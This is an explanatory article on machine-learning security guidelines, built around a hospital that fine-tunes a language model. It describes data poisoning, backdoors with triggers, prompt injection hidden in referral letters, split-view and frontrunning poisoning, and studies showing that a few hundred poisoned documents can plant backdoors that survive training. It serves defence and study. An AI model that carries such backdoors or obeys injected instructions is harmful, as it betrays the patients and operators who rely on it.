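# Security guidelines for machine learning: penetration testing, data validation and the handling of sensitive training data

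## What machine learning adds to ordinary information security

Security guidelines for machine learning recommend ways to protect computer systems whose behaviour comes from data. Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows, whereas a machine learning model develops its own, which nobody writes down, as training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well on examples. The guidelines therefore recommend the safeguards that any computer system needs, such as access restrictions, encryption and software updates, and also screening the training data, attacking the model in controlled tests, and limiting what personal or classified material goes into training. Much of the vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,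 2025), written for NIST, classifies the known attacks on such systems.

### From patient notes to a working model

Suppose a hospital wants software to draft discharge summaries. Building its own language model (a model trained on very large amounts of text to generate more text) would cost too much, so the hospital takes one that a technology company has already trained and trains it further on several years of its own patient notes. This further training is called fine-tuning.

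The work starts with data collection. Doctors and nurses typed most of the notes, but the records system also holds letters from other clinics and messages that patients sent through a web form. Anyone who can write to those sources can write to the training data. Changing or adding training data to alter what a model learns is called data poisoning. The hospital also inherits whatever the technology company collected. Companies gather text for such models from across the internet, and some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages' contents.

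Next, staff strip names and dates of birth from the notes, delete duplicates, and pair each set of notes with the summary a good doctor would have written. An attacker with access at this stage could edit the example summaries so that the model learns to leave out a certain drug allergy, or could disable the script that removes names.

During training, a program reads the examples in batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. The program relies on code libraries that outsiders maintain, and a tampered library can do damage that no inspection of the notes would uncover. In one attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the adversary manipulates the randomness in the training procedure to make the model less accurate on chosen categories of input. The technology company's model may also arrive with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen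 trigger. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive fine-tuning by a later user.

The hospital then stores the weights as a file. A thief who copies the file can query the model without limit, leaves no trace in the hospital's query logs, and can train away any refusals the developers built in. An intruder who can write to the storage can replace the model with a different one.

Once clinicians start using the model, an attacker may not need to break in. A referral letter could contain, in white type on a white page, an instruction to leave the patient's psychiatric history out of the summary. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it must process in a single stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form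 runs as a database command.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually sort such harms by the property the attacker violates. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn a piece of information. Integrity means that nobody has altered information without authority and that a system does what its owners intend. Availability means that authorised users can reach data and services when they need them. For the hospital, these properties mean the following.

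| | Training data | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the patient notes | Outsiders cannot copy the model or work out patient records from it | A summary does not disclose another patient's details |
| Integrity | Nobody has added, altered or relabelled notes without authority | The file is the one that training produced, and it holds no planted behaviour | A summary matches the record, even if a document contains hostile text |
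| Availability | Staff can reach the notes when they need to retrain | The hospital can restore a working copy after a failure | Clinicians get a usable summary in time |

The integrity of the weights is harder to verify than that of most files. To check a file, the hospital computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, then computes it again later and compares the two. This works equally well for detecting changes to a file of weights, but if somebody poisoned the notes before training, the hashes will match and the model will still be compromised.

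Researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to write "privacy" where other security specialists would write "confidentiality", and Vassilev and colleagues do the same. This can cause confusion, because a "privacy attack" in their sense may expose a patient's information or only the design of a hospital's model, which is a commercial loss but does not directly harm any patient.

### Where ordinary safeguards stop

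Ordinary security remains just as important, because an attacker with an administrator's password can copy the notes and the weights directly, without machine-learning techniques. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computer platforms to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, but stress that many AI systems are also vulnerable to those attacks. They also cite studies of real vulnerabilities that suggest organisations do best to protect data, models, software, networks and storage together.

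The hospital could do all of that well and still run a compromised model. Patches repair known faults in code, but a backdoor consists of unremarkable numbers in a weights file, which the server software reads correctly. A fully patched server can therefore host a poisoned model for as long as the hospital uses it. Scanning model files for known vulnerabilities helps with some supply-chain problems, but Vassilev and colleagues say that finding planted behaviour will require new methods.

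Monitoring has a similar gap. In May 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and research to discuss incidents involving AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop found that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. The finding comes from practitioners' discussion and doesn't include a rate of missed attacks. Such monitoring could miss the hostile referral letter because it crosses the hospital's network as a normal document, from a normal sender, to a user who is allowed to open it.

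Learned weaknesses are also hard to repair. A programmer can usually fix a fault in conventional code by changing the lines responsible and testing the result, but a model's tendency to leave out an allergy is not stored in any single weight. The hospital's surest remedy is to find and remove the bad notes, then retrain from the beginning or from a copy of the model saved before those notes went in. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights to reduce the influence of particular records, but they offer weaker guarantees. Investigators may not get that far, because a model can produce different outputs under similar conditions and they may be unable to reproduce the incident.

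Models can also leak confidential data in an unfamiliar way. They sometimes retain particular training examples so closely that an outsider can reproduce or infer them, which researchers call memorisation. A patient's details could appear in the model's answers even if the hospital's database logs recorded no unauthorised access. Encryption does not prevent this. Some cryptographic methods keep the notes hidden even during training, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers may still extract information from a model trained this way, because they only need to interact with the finished model.

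### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy covers predictive systems, which classify or forecast, and generative systems, which produce text, images and other content. For each, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Most attacks fall under evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks or misuse. These labels overlap because evasion and poisoning are methods, while privacy compromise and misuse are goals, and an attacker can use poisoning to reach either goal.

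In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, often with changes too small for a person to notice. The standard example is a stop sign with markings that make a vehicle's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. In the hospital, the more likely target is a model that sorts scans. A slight change to the pixels could make the model classify a suspicious scan as clear.

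Poisoning happens earlier, in training, and the taxonomy divides it by effect. Availability poisoning makes the model worse overall. Targeted poisoning changes its behaviour on a few chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning makes the change depend on a trigger pattern, so the attacker usually has to plant the pattern in the training data and then put it into an input after deployment. In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot change the labels and must poison the model through the examples alone. If the hospital's review checks only whether each summary is correct for its notes, it could pass every example poisoned this way.

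Privacy attacks draw information out of a trained model. The attacker may try to reconstruct training records, or only to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If a hospital trained its model only on patients with a rare disease, knowing that a patient's record was used is enough to reveal the diagnosis. Property inference concerns the dataset as a whole, such as the share of patients with some sensitive characteristic. Model extraction targets the model itself.

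Only the generative part of the taxonomy includes misuse as an attacker's goal. Misuse means getting the system to do something its owner has tried to prevent, such as giving instructions that could harm other people. A user can attempt this with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaking, and someone who has the model's weights can remove the restrictions by fine-tuning.

Which of these attacks a person can carry out depends on their access. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues list four forms of access. Every clinician in the hospital has query access, the ability to submit prompts. Anyone who writes a referral letter has resource control, the ability to change documents that the model will read. Control of the training data and control of the model are harder to get and allow more lasting damage.

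The taxonomy classifies attacks by the adversary's knowledge, from white-box attacks, where the adversary knows the training data and the model's design, to black-box attacks, where the adversary can do little more than send queries. Black-box attacks are the most practical to carry out. White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions and are mainly used to test how a system holds up in the worst case. An adversary who successfully extracts a model gains knowledge for the next attack. A hospital that fine-tunes an openly published model gives attackers some of this knowledge from the start, because anyone can download the original and practise on it.

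Accounts differ on how easy these attacks are in practice. When NIST announced the previous edition in January 2024, Oprea said that most of them were fairly easy to mount and that control of a few dozen training examples could be enough for poisoning. The 2025 edition describes poisoning as difficult in the real world because the adversary needs some control over the training process. Both can be true, since an attacker may need only a few examples but find it hard to get them into the training set. The documented cases support this reading. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after less than a day of exposure to Twitter users, along with attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from material the public supplied. By the same logic, a hospital that trains once on a closed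 archive runs much less risk from outsiders than one that retrains every week on incoming messages.

The taxonomy pairs attacks with defences but gives a sober assessment of the defences. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and researchers have begun to prove limits on what some popular defences can achieve. Vassilev and colleagues therefore call many existing mitigations "empirical and limited in nature": people adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Differential privacy is a partial exception because it provably limits how much one record can change the output of a computation. This guarantee protects the training records but does not stop model extraction.

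One response is to design the surrounding system as though the model were untrustworthy. The hospital could give the model only one patient's record at a time, prevent it from sending messages, and require a doctor to sign every summary. These measures limit the damage even if nobody discovers that the model is compromised.

That approach works less well with agents, systems in which a language model's output triggers actions whose results are fed back to the model. If the hospital allows its model to order tests and book appointments, the sentence hidden in a referral letter can trigger an order as well as a bad summary. Agents are also harder to contain. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the NIST workshop noted that an agent may have access to many tools and connected services, so disconnecting one machine may not stop it. The 2025 edition describes how attackers can hijack agents,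 but its dedicated section on the subject is less than a page long. A draft successor, SP 2400-102, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, focuses mainly on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST invited comments until 18 December 2026, so the details may change.

### Guidelines, standards, controls, overlays and laws

A guideline recommends measures and binds nobody unless a law, contract or policy adopts it. The NIST taxonomy is voluntary in this sense. A standard is a specification that a recognised body has agreed, precise enough for an organisation to claim that it conforms. A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation can put in place and check, such as requiring two people to approve any change to the weights. An overlay selects and adapts controls from a general catalogue for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence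 Systems*, for example, is a project to adapt the agency's SP 800-53 catalogue to five uses of AI, including the hospital's case of adapting a generative model. Recent US documents say "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. A law binds without anyone's adoption, and it can also make a guideline binding. US procurement rules, for instance, require contractors to implement SP 800-53, as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains.

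## Tracing where training data came from and detecting tampering

A hospital that wants to keep poisoned notes out of its model has to know where each note came from and whether anyone has changed it since. *AI Data Security* (2025) gives advice on both. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this information sheet with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It builds on 2024 advice about running AI systems developed by others, which CISA announced in *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024).

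### The ten practices

The agencies recommend that an organisation:

1. use reliable sources and record where its data came from;
2. check that data has not changed in storage or in transit;
3. sign datasets and every revision to them;
4. process data on trusted infrastructure;
5. sort data by sensitivity and restrict access to match;
6. encrypt it;
7. store it on certified devices;
8. use privacy-preserving techniques, such as replacing real names with invented ones;
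9. erase drives securely;
10. keep reassessing the risks.

Much of this is ordinary information security, and the agencies refer readers to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue for the general controls. Their advice on provenance, the record of where data came from and what people have done to it, goes further. They want organisations to keep this record in a signed, append-only ledger, a database that accepts new entries and reveals any change to old ones. In the hospital, an entry might name the clinic that sent a letter, the date it arrived, the script that removed the patient's name and the person who ran the script. Whenever somebody makes a lasting change to an item, such as cropping a scan, the new version gets its own entry describing the change. If one clinic's letters later turn out to be malicious, staff can use the ledger to find every training example that came from them.

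The agencies advise that a model's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so a discharge summary would carry the same restrictions as the notes it summarizes. The hospital needs to limit who can edit the notes as well as who can read them.

The agencies recommend encrypting data with AES-256, a widely used cipher, and using TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, when data is moving. They also recommend storage devices that meet FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. These measures keep outsiders from reading the notes, but an employee with legitimate access could still change a note before the system encrypts it.

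Before reusing or discarding a drive, an organisation should destroy the encryption key, erase the storage blocks or overwrite the data. This advice can conflict with the advice on provenance, because entries in a strictly append-only store cannot be removed. The agencies accept that older material may have to be deleted, and they recommend an append-only database only "where feasible". Erasing a drive also does not remove data that a trained model has already memorised.

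### How a hash and a signature protect a dataset

Suppose the hospital has gathered its notes into 2,000 files and will start training next month. A program computes a cryptographic hash of each file, the same kind of fingerprint the hospital can use to check its stored weights. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches an existing hash. The program lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, then hashes the manifest to produce a single value that depends on every character in the dataset.

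An intruder who can replace a file can often also replace the hash stored beside it, and the two will match, because a hash does not show who computed it. The hospital's data manager can address this problem with a digital signature. She has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Her software uses the private key and the manifest's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the manifest, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, vouches that the public key belongs to the data manager, so an intruder cannot pass off his own key as hers.

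The NSA and its partners recommend that whoever creates a dataset digitally sign the original, and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. An organisation that takes in an outside dataset should check it as well as it can, sign it on arrival, and verify the database again each time a training run draws on it. If that check fails, the agencies advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database. They also recommend signature methods that should withstand quantum computers, which may one day break the methods now in common use.

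A failed check means only that the data and the signature do not match. Somebody may have tampered with a note, but a damaged disk, an interrupted download or a colleague who corrected a spelling mistake without signing again would also make the check fail. Staff can compare the hashes in the manifest one by one to find out which of the 2,000 files changed.

A signature has the same limit as a hash of the weights. It proves that the data is unchanged since signing, but not that the data was sound when signed. False notes that arrived in March will pass every signature check if the data manager signed the dataset in April. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, warns in its guidance on AI supply chains that checksums and signatures do not cover changes made before publication. Finding those changes requires screening the content itself. Signatures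 also depend on keeping the private key secret, since a thief could use it to sign anything.

Hashes that come from the same place as the data protect against fewer problems. In *File checksums*, the user jwkirchenbauer asked for hashes to check a large dataset download from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. A staff member replied that the site already stores such files under their SHA-256 hashes. Users can therefore detect a damaged download, but if an attacker takes over a publisher's account and uploads a poisoned file, the site will compute a correct hash for that file too.

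### Datasets that consist of links

Hashes are especially useful when the people who assemble a dataset and the people who train on it fetch the data at different times. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, publishes image datasets of this kind. Its collections hold more than 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a caption with a link to an image on the public web, and LAION (2023) stressed that they contain no images themselves. Anyone training a model on them downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after LAION listed them.

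When a dataset is published as a list of captions and links to images, a website on the list may change hands before someone downloads its images. Owners lease domain names, and when a lease lapses, anybody can buy the name. The new owner can put a different image at the old address while the caption in the list stays the same. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, named this attack split-view poisoning, because the person who listed the image and the person who downloads it see different things. They also explain that maintainers publish links instead of images because the images can take up too much space (several hundred terabytes for LAION's largest collection) and because redistributing them can raise privacy and copyright problems.

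In 2022, the researchers looked up the domains in ten published datasets and counted the images on domains that had lapsed and were for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect the links.

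To test whether such small shares matter, the team replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total), left the captions unchanged, and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended in 60% of cases. When the goal was to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

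The team also bought six lapsed domains for each dataset to learn whether people still downloaded from these lists. They answered every request with a "not found" message, logged the traffic, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. All these figures describe what an attacker could have done in 2022 and 2023. The researchers found no sign of a real attack when they searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content. The Australian Signals Directorate writes that the joint sheet of May 2025 confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. For web-scale datasets, however, the sheet relies on this study, which poisoned nothing outside the researchers' own machines.

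#### Checking each image against its hash

Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple defence against split-view poisoning. The maintainer publishes a hash, *h* = *H*(*x*), with each image *x* he lists. Anyone who later downloads an image *x′* from the same address discards it unless *H*(*x′*) = *h*. If the maintainer is honest and hashed the image before any attack, the poisoning cannot succeed.

Harmless changes also fail the hash check, and websites routinely resize, crop and recompress their images. The researchers had kept an original copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a strict check would have discarded about 60% of what was still available. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would save most of the discarded images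 but provide little security, because an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also wrote a verification option for img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Users have to switch it on, and earlier experience suggests that many will not. Two older face datasets already included hashes before the study, but nearly all the download scripts people wrote for them ignored the hashes. Three large link-based datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes.

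LAION's hashes later helped it remove links to suspected illegal images. In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the dataset. According to LAION (2024), it had hashed the images early that year because of the poisoning study. It compared those hashes with child-protection organisations' lists of known illegal images and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open a picture. The revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion entries.

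Checking hashes would not have caught the illegal images, because they were already in the collection when LAION computed the hashes. LAION now relies on the hashes to keep unknown images out when people rebuild the dataset, but it specifies MD5 as the hash function. Researchers can construct pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash, so MD5 offers weaker protection than SHA-256 against someone who supplied the original image. This still matters because people continue to use these lists. In June 2026, LAION's Hugging Face page for one part of the revised collection showed 4,269 downloads in the previous month.

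#### Snapshots and raw web crawls

Wikipedia's content changes constantly, and training datasets use periodic snapshots of it. The snapshot programs run on known dates and read the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before a program reaches it. A volunteer may soon undo the edit, but it remains in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. They estimated from past edit records alone that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. They add that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. The joint sheet gives the same figure without this caution.

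Wikipedia could read the articles in random order when making a snapshot, or hold each snapshot back and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. The researchers calculated that waiting a day would catch about 90% of vandalism, and waiting five minutes would catch 50%. They told Wikipedia about the problem before publishing. In May 2025 the agencies still said that the snapshots were taken at known times.

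Raw crawls of the web are harder to protect because they have no moderators and no trusted original to hash. The NSA and its partners suggest, for example, accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. They advise organisations not to use such data for now if they cannot check it properly.

### Models from other suppliers

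The hospital in the example never downloads LAION's images or a crawl of the web, but the company that trained its model may have done both. The agencies therefore recommend that buyers consider asking model suppliers for a formal certificate that their systems are free from known compromised data. A supplier that never looked for poisoned data could truthfully give this assurance, because it covers only data known to be compromised. The agencies would also like suppliers to show test results for their filtering methods, but concede that nobody can yet prescribe exactly how to filter data on this scale.

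Government advice on suppliers has since become more specific. The Australian Signals Directorate published its supply-chain guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. The revision lists seven partner agencies, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) covers data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* says organisations that buy their AI systems should use the guidance to draw up questions and requirements for vendors.

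#### File formats and signatures

To share a model, developers save its weights and related components to a file, a process known as serialisation. Some formats, including Python's widely used pickle, can also carry instructions that run as soon as somebody opens the file. An attacker can hide malware in such a file and upload it to a model-sharing site. The October 2025 guidance cites research from that year showing that malicious model files still got past the security checks on popular sites.

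Formats such as safetensors hold a model's weights and a description of them but no executable code, and some loading software can be set to accept only weights. The Australian Signals Directorate says these methods rarely have significant downsides and recommends them wherever possible. An attacker can still scatter pieces of malware among the weights for another program to reassemble later, and a safe format does not protect against a backdoor.

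Model signing works like dataset signing. The developer hashes every file in the package, signs the manifest of hashes, and publishes the manifest and signature. The hospital checks both before loading the model, which lets it detect a substituted file and confirm who released the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches, and the hospital needs to sign the new version and record which original it came from. Otherwise, the signed record won't cover the training on the hospital's own data.

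A reproducible build is a stronger check. The developer releases the components and instructions, and the user assembles the model independently and compares hashes. For a large language model, this would mean repeating the training, which the hospital could not afford.

#### Inventories and documentation

Many software suppliers already provide a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials would also cover models and datasets. The hospital's might list the original model, its version and hash, the notes used for fine-tuning, and the code libraries. If researchers then discovered a backdoor in the original model, the hospital could look up which of its systems were built from it. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate described these inventories as still emerging and said that methods for tracking every change to a dataset since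 its creation were still in development. Like a signature, an inventory can be accurate even if a dataset it lists is poisoned.

Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding security information to two documents that developers already know, the model card and the datasheet. The model card, a short description of a model's purpose, training data and limits, would gain a section on how attractive the model is to attackers, where its data came from, what protections the developers applied, how they limit queries, and what security tests found. The datasheet, a questionnaire about a dataset, would gain security questions, including ones on known past attacks and future security updates.

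Appel acknowledges that a public card of this kind could help attackers, particularly when the model is openly available, and that the people who write it may not have the information it requires. A more basic obstacle is that developers often neglect the existing documents. Appel cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had the section on risks and limitations filled in. Nobody has yet shown that the extra section would make models safer. Appel suggests testing this by having an organisation document only some of its systems in the new way, attacking all of them with the same methods, and comparing how often the attacks succeed against each group.

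## Screening training data for poisoned and faulty examples

Signatures cannot reveal mistakes or planted falsehoods that were already in the hospital's notes, so staff also have to examine the notes' contents, which is called data validation. They can check whether each record is well formed, whether the labels are right, whether the collection as a whole looks as it should, and whether anybody has planted examples. The checks for accidents are easy to run and worthwhile, but they do little against a careful attacker.

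### Checks for accidental faults

Format and range checks compare every record with fixed rules. A rule might require that a patient's birth date comes before the admission date, that a dose falls within the usual range for the drug, or that no summary is empty. A program can apply such rules to the whole archive in minutes, and they catch failed exports, swapped columns and doses entered in grams instead of milligrams. They miss a wrong dose that falls within the range. Few rules apply to free text, so a false allergy written in ordinary English will pass. Rules that are too tight reject records of real but unusual patients, such as a premature baby whose weight fails a limit written for adults.

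Label checks test whether each example has the right answer attached. For the hospital, that answer is the model summary paired with each set of notes. Two clinicians can review the same summaries separately and compare verdicts, but raw agreement overstates their consistency when most summaries are fine. Suppose each clinician accepts 90% of the summaries and they agree on 94%. If each had accepted 90% at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67.

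Since clinicians cannot read everything, the hospital can also train a model on nine-tenths of the examples, use it to predict the labels of the remaining tenth, and repeat with a different tenth held out each time until every example has a prediction. Reviewers then check the examples where the model predicts a different label with high confidence. This finds isolated labelling mistakes but tends to miss errors that people make consistently, because the model learns those too. It also misses clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned examples have correct labels.

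Distribution checks compare a new batch of data with data from an earlier period. Staff might track the share of notes from each clinic, the length of the notes, and how often each drug appears. A sudden change usually means a broken feed, a double import or a clinic that has stopped sending notes. Small changes are hard to distinguish from normal variation. If a clinic supplies about 500 of 10,000 notes a month, its count typically varies by about 22 through chance alone, so ten malicious notes would not stand out.

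The same comparison continues after deployment, when the data a model receives may drift from the data it learned from. The notes may change, for example because the hospital opens a children's ward. Or the notes may look the same while the right answer changes, as when a new guideline adds a drug interaction that every summary should mention. Software can detect the first change from the notes alone, but detecting the second requires clinicians to keep grading a sample of summaries. An alarm does not identify the cause of the drift, so a hospital that responds by automatically retraining on recent notes could be training on an attacker's material. If it also updates its baseline every month, an attacker who adds material slowly can shift the baseline too. Keeping a fixed, older baseline alongside the current one makes this harder.

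### How few poisoned documents are enough

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model, regardless of how much data it was trained on. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model could mean an impractical number of documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in several hundred random tokens (words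 or fragments of words). A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally.

To measure this, the team gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. An increase of 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

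The fine-tuning results matter more to the hospital. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The team got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A large archive of clean notes may therefore protect the hospital less than it would expect.

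The pretraining experiments used a very simple backdoor, partly because the team could measure it without further training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the several further stages of training that developers normally put a model through before release. Anthropic writes in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour such as inserting vulnerabilities into code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The company also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting any document into the dataset, rather than the number of documents they need, because somebody who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

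In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker, survives later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, including poisoned examples, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. In the strongest attack, poison made up 0.1% of the original training data and the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request. The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they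 did as well as clean models on tests of ordinary ability.

This took far more than 250 poisoned documents. Judging by the team's figures for its smallest dose, 0.1% of the training data is about half a million documents. With 2,500, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. That figure comes from a single training run. A run with 20 times as much poison produced a lower rate, 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The experiment confirms that a pretraining backdoor can survive clean training. Because all the models were trained on the same amount of text, it doesn't show whether the number of documents needed for this harder behaviour stays constant as datasets grow.

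#### False medical information

An attacker can also do damage without a trigger, by teaching a model falsehoods. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset, in which the researchers replaced some of the text with medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, a New York health system, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000, significantly increased the risk of medical harm. That share is about six times what Souly and colleagues needed in their largest models.

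The researchers' defence screens the model's answers rather than the training data. Software compares the medical claims in an answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The method caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content caught and the share of flags that were correct, so these figures imply that about 80% of flags were correct and roughly one in five was a false alarm. In the hospital, such a screen could catch a summary that matches a drug with the wrong disease, but not one that leaves out an allergy, because an omission contains no claim to compare with the graph.

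### What a random sample can find

One way to look for poisoned documents is to have people read a random sample of the data. If a share p of the documents is poisoned, a sample of m documents has a 1 − (1 − p)^m chance of containing at least one. With 250 poisoned documents among 10 million, p is 0.000025, and a sample of 4,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one. If reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned documents they read, the chance of detection falls to about 5%.

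The reviewers would need to sample about 120,000 documents for a 95% chance of drawing even one poisoned document. At two minutes each, that is 4,000 hours of reading, and finding one would still leave 249. Sampling works much better on small datasets. If 250 of the hospital's 50,000 fine-tuning notes were poisoned, a sample of 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

China's national standard for generative AI services offered to the public, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Providers must sample each source before collecting data from it and again afterwards, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must then filter all the training data. In the standard's reference assessment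 method, evaluators manually check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. They also use software to check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

These rules work well for common problems but not for rare backdoors. If 8% of a dataset were unlawful, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 320 bad items, twice the 160 allowed, and the dataset would almost certainly fail. A dataset of 10 million documents could meet the 96% threshold with 400,000 bad ones, and 250 poisoned documents would be only 0.0025% of the total. The 10% software check would cover about 25 of those 250 on average, but its keywords and classifiers are designed to detect other kinds of content.

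The standard's list of unacceptable content includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. It also includes "false and harmful information", which might cover planted medical falsehoods, but a harmless-looking document that trains a model to respond to a trigger would fit none of the categories. CSET's translators explain that the Chinese word *ānquán* can mean either safety or security. They mostly chose "safety" because the drafters were concerned more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate sabotage. A companion standard covers pretraining and fine-tuning data. CSET translated a draft of it as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and says the draft's idea of safety includes physical safety, disinformation and the censorship of criticism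 of Communist Party rule.

GB/T 45654 covers backdoors separately, in its rules on model training, which require providers to inspect their models regularly and deal with any backdoors they find, for example by fine-tuning. The requirement does not specify a pass rate. Under the rules on labels, reviewers must check a sample of every batch of ordinary annotations by hand and send the batch back if they find inaccuracies. Somebody must approve each safety annotation individually. Annotators may not review their own work.

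### Filtering the data before training

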